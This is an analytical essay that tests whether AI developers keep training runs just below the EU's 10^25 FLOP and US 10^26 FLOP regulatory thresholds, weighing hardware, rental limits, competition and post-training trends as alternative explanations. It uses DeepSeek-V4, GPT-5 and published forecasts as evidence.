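Training a model with 10^25 FLOP in 90 days takes 3,700 H100s, which is more than a company can easily rent but fewer than it would normally buy. With 3,000 rented H100s, a developer could reach 8 × 10^24 FLOP in the same time. To go much further, it might have to sign a longer contract or wait for a delivery. Smaller developers' runs could therefore cluster below the EU threshold because of the limit on quick rentals, which falls at roughly the same point, and this could be mistaken for an effect of the regulation.

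Developers still commonly rent computing power for training. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* reports that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, disclosed in its prospectus that it owns no training clusters. A rental budget now buys more computation. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that chip performance per dollar had grown 49% a year since 2023. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips came to account for most spending.

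Limited hardware no longer explains why the biggest companies would keep a training run to 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 615,000. A 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP would occupy 0.2% of OpenAI's chips and 0.6% of SpaceXAI's.

These companies still have to choose how much of their computing to give to the final run. Epoch AI compared OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) after the two Chinese developers disclosed their research spending in January 2026. At all three, final training runs used a minority of research and development computing, and experiments probably used most of the rest. A company that cuts its final run by a fifth to free chips for experiments looks the same in the data as one that makes the same cut to avoid a law.

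### Chinese developers and DeepSeek-V4

American export controls limit the chips that Chinese developers can buy. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises an April 2026 estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025 (the median, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million). That was roughly a third of China's total, which implies a total of about two million, not much more than OpenAI alone was using. Two million is plenty for training runs of 10^25 operations, but many companies share those chips.

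One Chinese model released since the EU's duties began lies remarkably close to the threshold. DeepSeek's report *Towards Highly Efficient Million-Token Context Intelligence* (2026) gives V4-Pro, the larger of its two new models, 49 billion active parameters, and The Decoder reports that DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. The formula based on a model's design gives

6 × 49 × 10^9 × 33 × 10^12 ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP,

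which is 3% below 10^25. One more trillion tokens would have taken the main run to the line. DeepSeek also publishes its models for anyone to download, so it belongs to the group with the strongest motive to stay below.

Other evidence weakens the case further. DeepSeek trained the smaller model, V4-Flash, on 32 trillion tokens, almost as many as V4-Pro, although the V4-Flash run used only about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP and was not near a threshold. The supply of good text probably determined the number of tokens for both. V4-Pro is also about three times the size of DeepSeek-V3, a modest step for a company with limited hardware. The full text of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's engineers tested some of their software on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, so they were considering alternatives to Nvidia.

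More importantly, the Commission also counts training done after the main run. If that later training used 20% of the total compute, the share Erben and colleagues estimated for DeepSeek's R1, V4-Pro's total under the EU rules would be 1.2 × 10^25 operations. A developer trying to avoid the EU's duties would have stopped much earlier. Adding V4-Pro to the 21 models counted near the threshold lowers P only from 0.19 to 0.14.

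### Catching up with GPT-4

For two years after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, many developers wanted a model at least as good. Training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but later developers needed less because algorithms improved. Epoch AI's central estimate is that the compute needed for a given performance falls by a factor of three each year, with a range of two to six. At that rate, a developer could have matched GPT-4 a year later with about 7 × 10^24 FLOP.

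That figure falls in the bin just below the EU threshold, which held the most models in the earlier count. Most models in that bin with a compute figure used between 6 and 8 × 10^24 operations. Catching up with GPT-4 explains this better than avoiding the threshold, since a developer trimming a slightly larger run would have stopped closer to the threshold. But the range of estimates is wide and the models came out over nearly two years, so the match could be chance.

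Competition may also explain the sharpest drop in the earlier counts, at 5.6 × 10^25. Epoch AI observed in September 2025 that most of the best models since GPT-4 had used less than three times its compute, which would be about 6 × 10^25 operations. The leading companies were mostly competing within that range.

A preference for round numbers probably matters less. Inflection AI described Inflection-2's compute as approximately 10^25, so some developers may well plan in powers of ten. Others seem to plan by number of chips, such as the 25,000 that OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4 or the 100,000 in the cluster xAI built for Grok-3, and a round number of chips rarely gives a round number of operations.

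### Why GPT-5 was smaller

A flagship model can use less training compute than its predecessor for reasons unrelated to regulation. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, although each earlier generation had used about 100 times more than the one before.

Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. Researchers then developed new post-training techniques, based on reinforcement learning, that reward a model for reaching good answers by reasoning. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these techniques let a developer cut pre-training compute tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result by spending $20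 million on pre-training and still $2 million on post-training.

This does not explain why OpenAI didn't apply the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI says that doing so would have taken more time, experiments and post-training data than OpenAI had, while Anthropic was consistently ahead in coding. Josh You, an Epoch analyst quoted in Transformer, believes OpenAI saw GPT-4.5's weakness at coding as a disaster because a smaller Anthropic model beat it.

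OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the EU's duties began. Epoch AI's account explains the size of the run much better than avoidance of a threshold does. OpenAI already had several models above 10^25, so it had little to gain from a smaller one, and no law with a threshold of 10^26 applied in the United States that month. Epoch AI's account rests on outside estimates, though, and OpenAI has not published its own total for training compute.

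Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to be larger than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but Epoch's public figures that month still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, so outsiders can't check the prediction.

The change in training methods makes avoidance harder to recognise because both lower the amount of computation used in training. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified for building a highly capable model while staying below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and using more computation when the model answers questions. Companies building reasoning models already use the last technique for commercial reasons, and the thresholds do not count that computation.

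### Before and after a rule

The most obvious way to separate these causes is to compare run sizes at different stages of a law. For the EU, these are the agreement on 10^25 in December 2023, the start of the duties in August 2025 and the start of fines in August 2026. If developers are avoiding the threshold, runs should begin to cluster below it some time after the agreement, and the cluster should grow at each later stage. If hardware sets the sizes, they should change when new chips arrive.

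The EU's duties began while Blackwell chips were taking over, which makes the effects of the two harder to separate. But cheaper computation should push runs above the threshold, while the duties should keep them below it. If the cluster of runs just below the threshold grew as the same money began to buy twice as much computation, that growth would be hard to attribute to hardware. It could still reflect reinforcement learning, which was reducing the need for large pre-training runs at the time.

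Researchers also have to account for the time between planning a training run and releasing the model. A company that needed to buy chips would have waited about half a year for them, then trained for about three months before testing the model. The first models that such a company planned with the threshold in mind would have come out in late 2024 at the earliest, so a model released in the spring of 2024 belongs in the "before" group. Likewise, most models released in late 2026 provide little evidence about the effect of fines, because their developers planned them before August.

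The before-and-after comparison is weak because few models before 2024 were trained with close to 10^25 operations, and few developers have published their training compute since August 2025.

### The American threshold that lapsed and returned

A federal rule applied at 10^26 operations until January 2025, and a California rule has applied there since January 2026. If developers are avoiding the threshold, runs should cluster just below it in those two periods but not in the year between. Better hardware should push more and more runs past 10^26 whether or not a rule is in force.

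Hardware alone can explain why nobody crossed 10^26 FLOP in 2024. A run of that size takes about 37,000 H100s for 90 days, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023. The run would have used over a third of them, and OpenAI also needed chips to serve customers and run experiments. The same run would have used about 10% of OpenAI's chips by the end of 2024 and 2% a year later. If OpenAI's models were still below 10^26 in 2026, a shortage of chips could hardly be the reason.

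The year without a rule was not entirely free of possible regulatory effects either. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule. According to Kumar and Manning, it used the same threshold to identify "controlled models". Until the Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the framework, a developer could have expected new requirements above 10^26.

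The effect would also be small. By the earlier calculation, only runs planned slightly above 10^26 are worth trimming, so very few models would end up just below the threshold even if every developer behaved as the formula predicts. The Illinois audits that begin in 2028 may provide a better test.

### Developers that the law does not reach

A company that offers its models only outside the EU has no reason to care about 10^25. If companies are avoiding the threshold, training runs should therefore cluster just below it only among companies that sell in the EU. A general shortage of chips or money should affect companies whether or not they sell there.

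A crude version of this comparison uses the 21 models within one bin of the EU threshold and treats Chinese developers as if they didn't sell in Europe. Three of the five Chinese models are below the threshold (60%), as are 10 of the other 16 (63%). The shares are nearly identical, but a developer's nationality is a poor measure of its exposure to EU rules, since anyone in Europe can download Alibaba's Qwen models. All 21 models also predate the duties.

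Two problems would remain even with better data on where companies sell. Most developers that don't sell in Europe are probably Chinese, and export controls may keep their runs below 10^25 regardless of EU rules, which would hide a real difference between the groups. A company might also stay out of Europe because its model is above the threshold. That would move the model from the exposed group to the unexposed one, and the exposed group would look as though its members had trimmed their runs even if none had.

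Comparing exposed with unexposed models also requires more models than testing one group alone. If 8 of 10 exposed models and 5 of 10 unexposed ones were below the threshold, an exact test would give P = 0.17.

The revenue threshold in the American state laws offers a better test in principle, because avoidance and cost predict opposite results. The heaviest duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million, so avoidance should produce a cluster below 10^26 among large companies. Cost should hold back smaller companies. The chip time for a 10^26 run comes to $70 million or $160 million at the two prices used earlier, which is at least 14% of annual revenue for any company below $500 million.

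For the same reason, very few companies with revenue below $500 million will ever train a model of that size, and those that do will be start-ups with unusually rich investors. A researcher could instead follow one company as its revenue passes $500 million and the heavier duties begin the next year. But a company growing that fast is also increasing its training budget, so its runs would probably grow whether or not it wanted to avoid the duties.

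### Where a cluster moves

Clusters with different causes should move in different directions over time. Suppose that in 2024 a group of models sat at 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The table uses Epoch AI's growth rates to show where a similar group would sit in later years under each explanation.

| Why the models cluster | Yearly change | 2025 (FLOP) | 2026 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers have a fixed budget and chips improve | × 1.49 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^25 |
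| Developers stay a fixed distance behind the largest runs | × 5 | 4.5 × 10^25 | 2.3 × 10^26 |
| Developers match the same older model with better algorithms | ÷ 3 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| Developers avoid the EU threshold | None | 9 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 |

Only avoidance of the threshold would keep the cluster in the same place over time. This is probably the most useful comparison, because it needs no information about sales, revenue or when a company first heard of the law. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, a cluster caused by the law should also disappear from 10^25 within a year or two, while one caused by rental budgets would keep drifting.

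A researcher has to look for the densest part of the whole distribution of training compute each year. Someone who examines only models near 10^25 operations will always find that their average compute is near 10^25 and conclude that the cluster has not moved.

Over two years, improving chips would move a cluster by 0.35 orders of magnitude. With ten models in each year, errors in direct estimates would make the measured movement uncertain by about 0.06 orders of magnitude, which is small enough to detect the movement. With imputed estimates, the uncertainty would be about 0.19, so the movement would be barely detectable.

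Imputed estimates have a worse fault. They tend to overstate the compute behind newer models, and the error grows until someone refits the curve. A cluster of training runs that stayed at 9 × 10^24 operations would then seem to rise each year, and a regulatory effect would look like a hardware effect. The drift comparison is worth attempting only with models whose developers publish enough to estimate compute directly.

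Developers may also change category. A start-up that rented chips in 2024 could raise money and buy its own in 2025. Its training runs would then far exceed both thresholds, and the cluster of runs would come from a different set of companies.

### Placebo thresholds and exempt models

Hardware and competition can cause a drop in the number of models at any training-run size, while efforts to avoid regulation should cause one only at a size written into law. The earlier placebo tests relied on this difference, and the largest drop in those tests was not at 10^25 operations.

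There is little room for placebo tests between the EU and American thresholds, because they are only one order of magnitude apart and developers trimming runs to 10^25 would distort the counts up to about 2 × 10^25. Placebo values should also include sizes that hardware makes natural, such as the compute a standard cluster delivers in 90 days. If the drop at 10^25 is no bigger than the drops at those sizes, the law isn't needed to explain it.

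Models that the law exempts would provide a cleaner comparison. Narrow systems for biology or for playing games are not general-purpose models, so the EU threshold gives their developers no reason to limit training runs, and a cluster among them just below 10^25 FLOP would need another explanation. Epoch AI searched both fields for models above 10^25 FLOP and found none, so for now nobody can make this comparison.

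### Forecasts as a baseline

Two forecasts from spring 2025 estimate how many models would cross each threshold if developers ignored the law. Epoch AI combined trends in investment, chips, run length and the number of models released each year. Kumar and Manning projected the total computing available for AI, then divided it among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The counts below are cumulative. The brackets show the range from Epoch AI's conservative to aggressive scenarios and Kumar and Manning's 90% interval.

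| Forecast | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning, above 10^25 | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Kumar and Manning, above 10^26 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Epoch AI, notable models above 10^26 | About 10 | About 30 (10–80) | Not given for this date |

There is no sign of a shortfall at 10^25. Epoch's list had 33 models when its newest entries appeared, in about May 2025. At the 2024 pace of two releases a month, the total would have reached 47 at the end of 2025 and would reach about 71 at the end of 2026, close to Kumar and Manning's central figures. This is an extrapolation, since nobody has published a complete count for 2026.

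The gap at 10^26 looks large, with three published models against a forecast of at least 10 by the start of 2027 in both studies. Undisclosed models may account for some of it, but even if companies disclosed everything and the shortfall remained, it would be a poor measure of avoidance.

Kumar and Manning may have forecast too many very large models partly because they overestimated the share of computing that goes to final training runs. They assumed that companies would use 40% of their AI computing in 2025 and 2026 to train models for release. Epoch AI's later evidence suggests much less. OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, and if final runs took less than half of the research share, as in the comparison with MiniMax and Z.ai, they used under a quarter of the total. Kumar and Manning's assumption about growth has held up better. They expected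 the computing used for AI to grow about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. The smaller share for final runs could therefore explain why there are fewer very large models than they forecast, even if no company avoided a rule.

Trimming runs to stay below 10^25 operations would also barely change the totals. Kumar and Manning's central forecast for the end of 2026 has 77 models above 10^25, 53 of them below 10^26. If those 53 were evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, about nine would lie below 1.5 × 10^25. If half of the developers of those nine trimmed their runs, the total would fall from 77 to about 72, well within the forecast interval of 51 to 119. Only a much larger effect, such as companies abandoning big models altogether, would be detectable in this count.

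A forecast may be more useful for the shape of the distribution than for the total. Kumar and Manning found that models ten times larger received, as a group, about 8 to 13 times as much computing. If the larger models use ten times as much in total and ten times as much each, there are equally many models in both groups. Ranges of equal width on a logarithmic scale should then hold roughly equal numbers of models, and without any law, a model close to a threshold should have a 49% to 51% chance of being below it. This supports the even split assumed in the binomial tests, although Epoch AI's historical data suggest that slightly more than half would be below.

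The pattern breaks down near the largest runs, where there are few models. In 2024 the largest run with a published estimate was within a factor of four of the EU threshold of 10^25 operations, and the largest known run is now about 50 times the threshold. The distribution of models should therefore be smoother around 10^25 in 2026 than it was in 2024, and a drop there would be harder to attribute to the limit of what companies could build.
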